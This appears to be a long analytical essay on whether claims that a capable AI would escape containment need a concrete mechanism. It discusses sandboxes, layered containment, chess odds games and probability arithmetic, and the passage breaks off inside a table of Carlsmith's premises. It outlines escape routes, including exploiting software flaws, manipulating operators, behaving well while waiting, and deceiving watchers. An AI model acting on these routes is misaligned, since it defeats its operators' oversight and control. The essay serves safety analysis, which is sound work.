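# How much mechanistic detail to demand before accepting that a capable AI system will escape its containment

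## The demand for a mechanism and the claims it applies to

AI containment is the practice of running an AI system behind technical and organisational barriers, so that it can act only where its operators permit. Whether such barriers could hold a system much more capable than its operators is an old dispute in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the dispute is about what counts as enough evidence. Sceptics ask exactly how a system would get out. Defenders of the risk argument answer that the method does not matter, because a sufficiently capable system would find some way out, and people less capable than the system cannot expect to know the way in advance.

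The exchange took place on stage in 2023, after a TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for decades that superhuman AI would probably be fatal to humanity. The host, Chris Anderson, noted that Yudkowsky could not predict how an AI would break out, but asked him to describe one or two possibilities. Yudkowsky first explained why the question is hard, comparing it to predicting the exact moves of a stronger chess program.

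Sceptics ask for a mechanism because intelligence is only one of the things a plan needs. Acting in the physical world also takes equipment, time and other people's cooperation, and a story that leaves these out omits the steps where plans usually fail. Sceptics also complain that when someone finds a flaw in a scenario, its defender replies that the flaw doesn't matter. Defenders worry that if they name a specific path, listeners will conclude that blocking it solves the problem.

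Taking the danger seriously can also be a reason to demand a mechanism. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they fault AI safety researchers for reasoning from first principles and describing loss of control in "comparatively vague" terms. They fear complacency, since a reader who learns only that disaster is conceivable may wait for clearer signs before doing anything.

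### Containment and escape

Writers on the subject use "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably, as *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) does explicitly. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy require a container to stop the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and to keep the testers' observations trustworthy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with the breadth of human ability.) The second requirement is easy to forget, but a container fails it if the system can rewrite its own log files, even if the system cannot reach the internet.

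The most common containment tool is the sandbox, an isolated environment in which software runs with restricted access to everything else. One definition in the *Sandbox* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, is a controlled environment that keeps a program from using any system resources except those it is authorised to use. A virtual machine is a heavier tool of the same sort that runs one operating system inside another and limits the inner one's control of the hardware.

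An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Shirey (2007) illustrates it in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* with two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk between them. This arrangement depends on the person, and people are unreliable. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create unintended connections across an air gap just to get around a technical problem, and that an air gap does not protect the test data.

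None of these tools was fully secure when Babcock and colleagues wrote, and security researchers were still finding flaws in operating-system sandboxes and the leading virtual machine software. The paper therefore proposes layers of containment. A system would have to break an inner layer before it could probe the next, and detectors in the outer layers would alert developers partway through an attempt. Layers add expense and inconvenience. Babcock and colleagues call a measure "light" if it is about as much trouble to use as a software library, and "heavy" if it severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought that AGI research in 2016 needed only light measures and that researchers would probably not adopt heavier ones.

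An escape is any unauthorised action by an AI system that takes effect outside its containment. The system does not have to copy itself anywhere or stay free for long. A single forbidden network request would be an escape, even if the operators dealt with it within hours. Loss of control is a much larger event. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which advanced systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

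### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a capable AI will escape, with disastrous results, is making at least four claims:

- The system could get out of some containment.
- It would try to.
- It would succeed against a particular containment that competent people had built with care.
- The escape would lead to catastrophe.

Defenders often present these claims as one chain. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, an essay on the defenders' side, argues that training gives powerful systems unintended goals by default, that such a system could likely escape "given realistic levels of security", and that it would then pursue outcomes catastrophic for humans. Because of the qualification about security, a reader can accept everything the essay claims about AI and still reject the escape step, because a frightened developer or government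 would pay for security well above the realistic level.

Each link needs its own evidence, starting with ability and inclination. The Singapore Consensus treats capabilities and propensities as separate objects of study, where a propensity is how often, and why, a system uses the abilities that undermine control. If researchers instruct a model to break out of a sandbox and it does, they learn what it can do under instruction but little about what it does unasked. Arguments about motives, in turn, don't establish ability. Babcock and colleagues argue that many systems with goals, if they knew that people were testing them, would want to pass the test and take control of the test environment. This argument would hold equally for a system far too weak to succeed.

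Judgements about ability also go out of date. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded broad agreement among experts that the AI systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were limited. That reasoning was sound for those systems, but it does not extend to more capable successors, and it does not address what those successors would be inclined to do.

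The two sides most often talk past each other over the step from "some containment" to "this containment". Flaws in commercial sandboxes show that some containers leak, but they are weak evidence about a layered container with detectors, where a system would have to succeed several times in a row without anyone noticing. Defenders of the escape claim do not say that every container leaks. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would work, though nobody could then use the system for anything.

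The defenders' claim, then, is about containment that leaves the system useful. Their example is a system that may talk to only one person, Alice. To get miraculous new technology from it, Alice will have to carry out steps she does not understand, which makes her the system's arms and legs. This is a better argument than "it would get out of anything", but it is strongest for the most ambitious uses. Many arrangements, including the multiple-choice channel, fall between the system in concrete and the one that talks to Alice, and people might get something of value from them at much lower risk. Settling whether any of these is safe enough and useful enough to be worth building requires examining particular designs, not just making a general claim about intelligence.

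The same page makes a second argument, that developers will not box their systems because they already connect them to the internet and let them run code. This argument needs no theory of escape, and readers can check what developers already do. It bears on how much containment there will be, but leaves open how well a good container would work if somebody built one.

Dubber and Lazar find the last link, from escape to catastrophe, the most neglected. They call the mechanism by which a system with bad objectives would cause large-scale damage unspecified, and a proven sandbox escape would not supply it. Disaster also does not require an escape. The Singapore Consensus lists other ways people could lose control, including deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems and AI's slow accumulation of economic, cultural and governmental influence.

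### Four levels of detail

Someone can support any of these claims in more or less detail. With the least detail, they say only that the system will get out, without explaining how. Dubber and Lazar summarise Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in roughly these terms, as holding that a superintelligence could outsmart any containment.

At the next level of detail, the claimant names a class of route. The system would exploit a software flaw, manipulate a human operator, or take advantage of a misconfiguration such as a forgotten connection across an air gap. The level after that is a specific path, with steps that someone could examine one at a time. The last level is a demonstration, in which a system actually gets out.

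Security engineers use a diagram called an attack tree, which shows how these levels relate. As Shirey describes it, the root is the break-in and the branches are the ways of achieving it. At an OR-node, any one of the branches below is enough, while at an AND-node the attacker needs all of them. A claimant who offers only the outcome has named the root, and one who offers a class of route has named a large branch. A named path runs down to the ends of the branches and includes everything the AND-nodes require. A demonstration means that somebody has followed the path and it worked.

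Babcock and colleagues sketch a specific escape path in their example of an AGI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and cares only about its score. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which it treats as part of the world. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game, and the system does the same to raise its score. It then finds a flaw that lets it run code on the host machine, where scores can go higher still. From there, depending on how its developers configured the server, it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores. A critic can dispute each of these steps separately. The example also shows that a system could try to escape without wanting freedom.

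More detail makes a claim easier to check and easier to refute. If a critic shows that the host machine has no such flaw, the Mario path fails, but the broader claim that the AI could escape through some software flaw still stands. A demonstration is conclusive only for the system and container tested, and it becomes weaker evidence as either changes. It can also be dangerous to run. Babcock and colleagues note that the tests that would show whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". They suggest putting a human security researcher in the AI's position, which is safer but shows only what a human can do. For the strongest systems, accepting nothing short of a demonstration means asking someone to run the experiment that containment is meant to make safe.

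Some of the disagreement arises because sceptics who ask for a mechanism could be asking either how the system would escape or how it could. People who expect an escape can reasonably decline to predict what a superior system would choose to do. They can still describe one workable path, preferably one that human attackers have already used. Sceptics usually want such a path, but the replies they get often treat the question as a request for a prediction.

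### What the detail is for

People who ask for a mechanism may want a reason to believe the claim, a way to test it, or guidance on what to fix. An answer that serves one of these purposes can be useless for the others.

Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, observes that people who study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks a person first hearing of such a risk may reasonably assign a probability of something like 10% to its ending in catastrophe by default. If the risk resists analysis, that first impression may persist for years because nobody has found a way to examine it. This is a fair reason to press for detail about AI escape, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since analysis might have raised the estimate.

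Developers can only test for something that can be observed to be present or absent. The claim that a model "would get out somehow" gives them nothing to look for. Carnegie Endowment (2024) work on "tripwire capabilities" tries to identify specific abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and whose appearance would trigger strong and possibly costly protective measures. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind. Setting a tripwire does not require knowing the whole escape path. Knowing the general type of route is often enough, because a developer can test whether a model finds new software vulnerabilities without knowing which one it would use.

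Guidance on what to fix needs the most mechanistic detail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a method from safety engineering to trace each loss back to a hazard, then to a type of scenario, then to a causal factor, and finally to the feature of AI that underlies it. In one entry, the operators' system carries out a control action improperly because designers had optimised an AI agent to flag conversations containing particular terms. An engineer can change what the agent is optimised for, but if the cause given is "the AI is smarter than we are", the only fix is not to build it.

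The reply that it does not matter how the system would escape is therefore meant for people who want a reason to believe that it will. Even if the reply persuades them, it cannot help an engineer who already believes this and has a container to repair. Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating the lack of guidance as evidence that the claim is false, though a true claim can still give an engineer nothing to work with. Dubber and Lazar's complaint about missing "action-relevant guidance" is mostly practical, and it would stand even if every defender's prediction were correct.

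### Chronology

- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argues that confining a superhuman machine is impractical.
- 2002: Yudkowsky, playing a boxed AI in a text chat, persuades a human gatekeeper to let him out.
- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers calls a truly leakproof simulated world "impossible, or at least pointless", a remark that Roman Yampolskiy repeats in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).
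- 2014: Bostrom argues that developers need robust control measures before superintelligence arrives.
- 2016: Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set out requirements for a container that researchers might actually use.
- 2020: Yampolskiy concludes that powerful AI is uncontainable, while noting that a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs.
- 2024: The interim international report finds broad agreement that existing systems pose no significant risk of loss of control.
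- 2025: Dubber and Lazar criticise loss-of-control accounts for leaving the mechanism out.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations.
- August 2026: The Singapore Consensus describes loss of control as a risk that researchers can increasingly study through capabilities, propensities and empirical trends.

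## Predicting the result of a contest without predicting the moves

People who say that a capable AI would escape "somehow" are predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Such predictions are common and often sound. Hardly anyone can predict which moves Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will play in its next game against an amateur, but it is easy to predict that Stockfish will win. If the same reasoning applies to a confined AI, sceptics don't need to know the escape route before accepting that the AI will escape.

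### Kasparov, the airport and RandomBlue

A weak chess player asked to guess Garry Kasparov's next move will name the best move they can find, and they will name the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it then means for this person to believe that Kasparov is the better player. He answers that the belief predicts the game will end in one of the very many positions that count as wins for Kasparov, so a draw or a loss would count against it.

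Yudkowsky's other example is a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took a different route. Yudkowsky says the visitor has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

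Some commenters on the essay found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that anybody who sets a thermostat can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, and that we trust Kasparov to win because of his track record. Another mentioned pinball, where the ball ends up in the hole at the bottom by a path nobody can calculate. A third replied that pinball is different, because the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up. One can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities of each of his moves without also knowing that he is trying to win.

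*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment and other subjects, describes how people can become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about the final result. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, might play next. If the spectator has no idea which of 20 legal moves it will choose, they can assign 5% to each. Suppose also that a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. But in a game against each, the spectator would expect to lose to Deep Blue and could reasonably hope to beat RandomBlue.

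A surprising move also means different things in the two games. If Deep Blue plays a move the spectator thought unlikely, it has estimated that this move gives it a better chance of winning than any alternative. The move is probably better than it looked, so the spectator should raise their estimate of Deep Blue's chance of winning. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably just drawn a bad move at random.

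Only someone with limited computing power can predict the result of a contest without predicting the moves, because someone with unlimited computing power could trace every sequence of moves to its end. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point in a footnote, using Stockfish 17 as the example. The rules of chess determine which moves lead to which results, but no player can see all the consequences of the rules, and a stronger player sees more of them. So a person can know more about the likely result than they could work out from their best guesses about the moves. The page applies this to AI and argues that the smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

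I think RandomBlue is best read as a proof of consistency, and the defenders are right that someone can coherently be unsure of every move and nearly sure of the result. But the example doesn't establish when that confidence is justified. The spectator has to believe already that Deep Blue is the stronger player, and in chess that belief comes from results.

### The rating behind the confidence

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, which estimates it from past results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the formula for A's expected score is:

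E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An amateur rated about 1100 is 2449 rating points below Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. Dividing that difference by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million. The amateur can therefore expect about one point, equal to one win or two draws, from every 1.3 million games.

This calculation comes from titotal's blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, which describes some games discussed again below. Titotal warns that Elo estimates are crude for very large gaps, and guesses that the amateur's real chance is even lower, roughly the chance of happening to trigger a bug in Stockfish. The exact figure hardly matters, since nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

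The forecast is a little weaker against the best humans. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the program a rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score about 100 points for every point scored by Magnus Carlsen at his peak. A footnote adds that Carlsen's one point would almost certainly come from two draws. The forecast is weaker again against another top program. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 in the 100-game final of an engine championship in early 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026).

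This confidence rests on thousands of recorded games, which took decades to accumulate. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, gives the main dates. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet by 4.5 to 1.5, though he lost a game. Programs beat grandmasters in 1988, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by only 3.5 to 2.5. McCarthy and Newell lost the bet because they expected the right outcome too soon.

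### What carries over to a confined AI

Besides Stockfish's record, a forecast that it will win relies on fixed rules, a known goal and equal starting material. None of these three conditions would hold in quite the same way for a confined AI much more capable than its operators.

There is no record of competent operators trying to contain a system far above human ability. All the results so far come from weaker systems.

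The rules are also less certain than in chess, where both players know every legal move. A contained system can do whatever the hardware, software and staff actually permit, and the developers do not know everything they permit. This helps a system that finds a flaw, but the operators can change the rules during the contest by fixing the flaw or switching the machine off.

Stockfish's programmers built it to win, but whether an AI would try to escape is a separate question. Arbital partly answers the objection that the AI's goals are unknown. If people found a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, observers may be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goals. If more access would serve almost any goal, then perhaps nobody needs to know which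 goal the system has. This is a reason to expect a tendency to seek more access, but it doesn't show how strong that tendency is in a particular system or whether training could remove it.

The comparison with chess looks weakest on starting material. A boxed AI system runs on somebody else's hardware, with limited access to the outside, and people can turn it off. Chess ratings describe games between players with full sets of pieces, so a rating alone can't predict the result when the stronger side starts with much less. Chess has an old custom for this case, called playing at odds, in which the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the game.

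### titotal's handicap games

Titotal played Stockfish 14 at its strongest setting on the chess site Lichess, after deleting some of the program's pieces. Titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100.

With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other after blundering a queen. With Stockfish missing both bishops, the results were about even, over what seem to have been only a few games. With Stockfish missing a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed roughly 30 more to get a win, a win rate of about 2%. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, it won every game.

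The winning method was to avoid terrible mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a full set is worth 39 points, so a player receiving queen odds starts with 39 against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The method fails at rook odds because the extra rook sits in a corner until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the advantage by the time the rook came into play. Operators of an AI system could have the same problem if their main advantages, such as control of the power supply, only help once they notice that something is wrong.

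Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought the details of such a fight were beside the point, because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. Titotal replied that the same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish beats titotal even when it starts without its queen, and it doesn't. Titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome.

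Titotal acknowledges that the experiment provides very little evidence about what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with an AGI. The real world has secret information, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side, though people could also have an enormous advantage in resources if they caught the system early. An advantage is also worth less to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around a thousand Elo points when the weaker player is near international master level, but perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old.

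Critics of the experiment raised a different problem, which is that Stockfish chooses moves assuming its opponent will answer well. It therefore does little to lead a weak human into a mistake from a position that is lost against good play, so the games give only a lower bound on what a strong program could do at odds. Titotal had partly anticipated this, wondering whether a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish by picking traps that an amateur would miss. Other people have since built programs that set such traps.

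### The Leela odds bots

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. Volunteers adapted it for odds games. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how they spent the first year adjusting a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. They then trained separate networks for particular handicaps, and these networks were much stronger.

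Several of the matches were against elite players. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches played by Hikaru Nakamura, whom *Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) calls the world number two. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers a tournament of slow games and collects earlier blitz results. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat a bot that gives up its queen in return for a knight.

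| Leela's handicap | Time per player | Human side | Leela's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Bullet (very fast) | Nakamura | Drawn match | Kaufman |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
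| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize. Before he won it, the bot had scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players at the fastest time limits. At queen odds, where titotal beat Stockfish nine times out of ten, a human now needs to be close to international master strength to break even with Leela in blitz.

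These results cast serious doubt on any estimate of how much material makes up for how much skill. By titotal's reckoning, removing the engine's queen let an 1100 player perform like one rated about 3900, a gain of some 2,800 points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggests that a point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo against its bot, which would make a queen worth about 630. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the second compares one large handicap with another, but the opponent's design clearly matters a great deal. Anyone who had used the Stockfish games to decide how large a safety margin was enough would have been wrong within a couple of years, even though the rules of chess hadn't changed.

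Humans do better against the engine when they have more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one, drew seven and lost six of 14 games at knight odds. All six losses came in the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. From the Jerusalem results, Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 should score evenly at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. Even with hours to think, nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

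Participants in the queen-for-knight contest found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves while it was far behind. Draws didn't help anyone win the prize money, but for people guarding an AI, a draw is a success because the system is still contained. It is easier for the weaker side to hold its position than to win, which is what most of these players were trying to do.

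*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games by players of many strengths, suggests that its own figures overstate the bot's strength, because the author tends to win more often than they predict. The author opposes plans to keep AI researchers in a box and make them solve alignment, and considers odds chess "a tiny analogue" of the situation. But the author mostly agrees with supporters of those plans about how plausible escape is for AI near the human level, and rejects the plans for other reasons. The games can't settle the dispute over the plans, but they are better evidence against the common intuition that the side with more resources must win.

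### More moves, and moves off the board

Defenders of the escape claim also reply, without relying on Leela, that intelligence matters more when there are more possible moves. Any adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any machine, because the game has too few moves for extra intelligence to matter. Chess has far more moves, and the real world has more still. On this view, people in the real world are like children playing their third game of chess, and a modest advantage in intelligence could outweigh a very large disadvantage in resources.

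A container is meant to reverse the trend from noughts and crosses to chess by leaving the AI a game with few moves. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, lost repeatedly at queen odds and gave up. Later they beat a Leela with no bishops or knights on roughly the ninth or tenth try. Once the bot was down to a few pieces, it had so few possible moves that a near-beginner could check each one for danger. An AI that can only answer multiple-choice questions is in a similar position, at least as long as the questions really are its only way to act.

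A second reply is that a contestant in the real world can act outside the game. A chess player who starts without a queen has to play on anyway, but an AI in a weak position could behave well and wait for a better one, recruit sympathisers, or deceive those watching it. Many stories about humans defeating an AI by force assume that it would start a fight it was bound to lose, which even a sensible human would avoid.

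This is a serious objection to using titotal's games as reassurance. But the people can also act outside the game. They can pause the contest, inspect the system, run the same situation again with a fresh copy, or use a weaker AI they trust to watch the stronger one. The AI could also plan an alliance without having the means to form it.

The reply also weakens the defenders' own argument. If the real world is so unlike chess that handicap games are poor evidence about it, then Stockfish's record is poor evidence too. A defender can say that the differences all favour the AI, and may be right, but that is a new claim about the world, which Stockfish's results can't support.

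### Chaos and missing information

Some sceptics argue that the complexity of the real world limits every planner, however intelligent. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with pinball. Two balls that start in almost the same place and hit the same round disc leave in slightly different directions, and each later collision widens the gap. According to AI Impacts' summary, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, about the size of the discs. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path among the discs for more than 12 bounces.

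Missing information has a similar effect. A system that has read everything people have written still lacks facts that nobody has measured, and some plans need experiments before anyone can tell whether they work. Operators can add to the missing information by withholding details of how they monitor a confined system.

The mathematics of chaos is not in dispute, but it concerns prediction, and an agent that wants a result usually needs control. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room's temperature without a weather forecast. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the discs. Heninger himself describes this as a strategy of avoiding the chaotic parts of the board. Engineers hold chaotic plasma in place in experimental fusion reactors by measuring and correcting it very quickly.

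Chaos limits some escape plans much more than others. It offers very little protection against a breakout through a software flaw, which may take a short series of steps on a machine that behaves the same way each time and gives an error message after each failure. A plan that depends on how dozens of people will behave over several months is much harder to steer, especially for a system that rarely learns what those people are doing. Anyone who claims such a plan would work should explain how the system would notice and correct its mistakes.

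### When a forecast of the result is enough

Even a much stronger player can fail to win against a fortress, a chess position in which the weaker side has closed every square through which the attacker could enter and can shuffle its pieces safely for as long as it likes. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen to build one. Stockfish had evaluated its own position as essentially winning, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which a human can see at once that the game is drawn while Stockfish evaluates its own position as winning. It concludes that an AI could have blind spots like this and still defeat humanity. That is true, but the fortress also shows that superior skill doesn't guarantee a way in. Arbital allows for such cases, saying that Vingean unpredictability may break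 down in a domain that is extremely simple and sufficiently closed.

An outcome prediction can therefore stand without a mechanism when these conditions hold:

- The agent is trying to reach the outcome, or would be under the circumstances in question.
- It has a record of success in this kind of task, by a wide margin, against opponents like the ones it will face.
- The record covers starting conditions like the present ones, including resources, information and time.
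- There is some reason to think that a route exists, even if nobody can name it.

The drive to the airport meets all of them. So would a forecast that an AI that has repeatedly broken out of one type of sandbox when instructed to will break out of another sandbox of that type, given the same instruction and tools. It would be unreasonable to demand the AI's exact route before accepting that forecast.

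If the developers remove the tools, fix the known flaws and leave the system a single narrow channel, the old record no longer covers the starting conditions, and the new container might be very secure. The system might still get out, and a much more capable successor might find an opening that nobody has thought of. But the forecast now needs other support, and the most useful would be an account of what kind of opening could remain.

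## How detail and missing detail change a probability

An account of a possible way out of containment can also mislead, because people tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though each added step makes it less likely to be true.

A story with several steps is a conjunctive claim, meaning that it is true only if every part of it is true. For two steps, A and B, the rule is:

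P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the probability of B given that A has happened. It can't exceed 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. For example, the probability that a system finds a flaw in its sandbox and then reaches the internet can't exceed the probability that it finds a flaw.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people break this rule. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

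Tversky and Kahneman also tested professionals at a forecasting congress in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

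Some psychologists think the Linda result comes partly from how people interpret the wording, because a listener may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The forecasters can't have made that mistake, since none of them saw both descriptions. They were also more like someone reading about AI, who usually sees one story at a time, without a shorter version to compare it with.

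The forecasters have a partial defence. Those who were asked only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland, in which case 0.14% was too low and the longer description reminded the other group of a real danger. The two averages still can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was further off.

### Listing the parts of a general event

Tversky and Derek Koehler took up this kind of reminder in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. When a list of its parts replaces a general description, s stays the same or goes up, because the list can remind people of cases they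 would otherwise overlook.

In one study, Stanford students estimated on average that 58% of deaths are due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average estimate was 32% when students judged the category as a whole, but the estimates for its parts added up to 53%.

More than nine in ten American deaths at the time were from natural causes. Listing the parts therefore moved one estimate closer to the truth and the other further from it. So the effect gives no general reason to trust estimates based on either the short description or the long one.

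Someone who hears only a general description, such as "it would get out somehow", may give escape too low a probability because no particular route comes to mind. If the speaker then lists ten routes, including software flaws, bribed staff and forgotten cables, the listener's estimate will probably rise, even if the speaker doesn't say how likely any of them is to work.

### How much "somehow" contains

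A disjunctive claim is true if at least one of several alternatives is true. "Somehow" is short for a disjunctive claim about all the routes out, including those nobody has thought of. Its probability is at least that of the likeliest route and at most the sum of all of them. If there are n routes, each with probability p, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one works is:

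1 − (1 − p)^n

The figures below are invented to show how the arithmetic behaves. They are not estimates for any real container.

| Routes | How the routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at 5% each | Independent | 40% |
| Ten at 5% each | All work or all fail together | 5% |
| Ten at 0.1% each | Independent | 1% |

Ten independent escape routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but it would take about 510 independent routes at 0.1% each to reach the same chance. "There are so many ways it could get out" is therefore a good argument only if the speaker has some reason to think that the individual ways have more than a negligible probability.

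If each route does have a meaningful probability, blocking one hardly helps. Going from ten independent routes at 5% each to nine lowers the total from 40% to 37%. This partly justifies the defenders' worry that listeners will want to fix the one path they hear about and then relax. A barrier across every route helps much more. If an escaping system must also get past a second layer, and has a 10% chance of doing so whichever route it took, the 40% falls to 4%.

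Routes out of a container are rarely independent, because they all depend on how capable the system is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is capable enough to give each of ten routes an independent 50% chance of working, and that otherwise none of them works. Each route then has a 5% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is about 10%, rather than the 40% it would be if the routes were fully independent. If the system is that capable, the chance rises to 99.9%. Two people who agree on these figures could still disagree about escape if one calls it nearly certain for "a sufficiently capable system" and the other calls it unlikely for the particular system they are assessing.

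The size of each probability is also easy to get wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that an argument listing many possible routes to an outcome can produce a probability that is much too high, just as an argument with many necessary steps can produce one that is much too low. People find moderate probabilities reasonable and tiny ones arrogant. A listener who gives each of ten far-fetched routes 5% to be open-minded ends up with a total of about 40%. If an honest estimate for each route was 0.1%, the total should have been about 1%.

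### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's April 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is the best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a whole argument about AI catastrophe. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

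| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion) | 65% | 14% |
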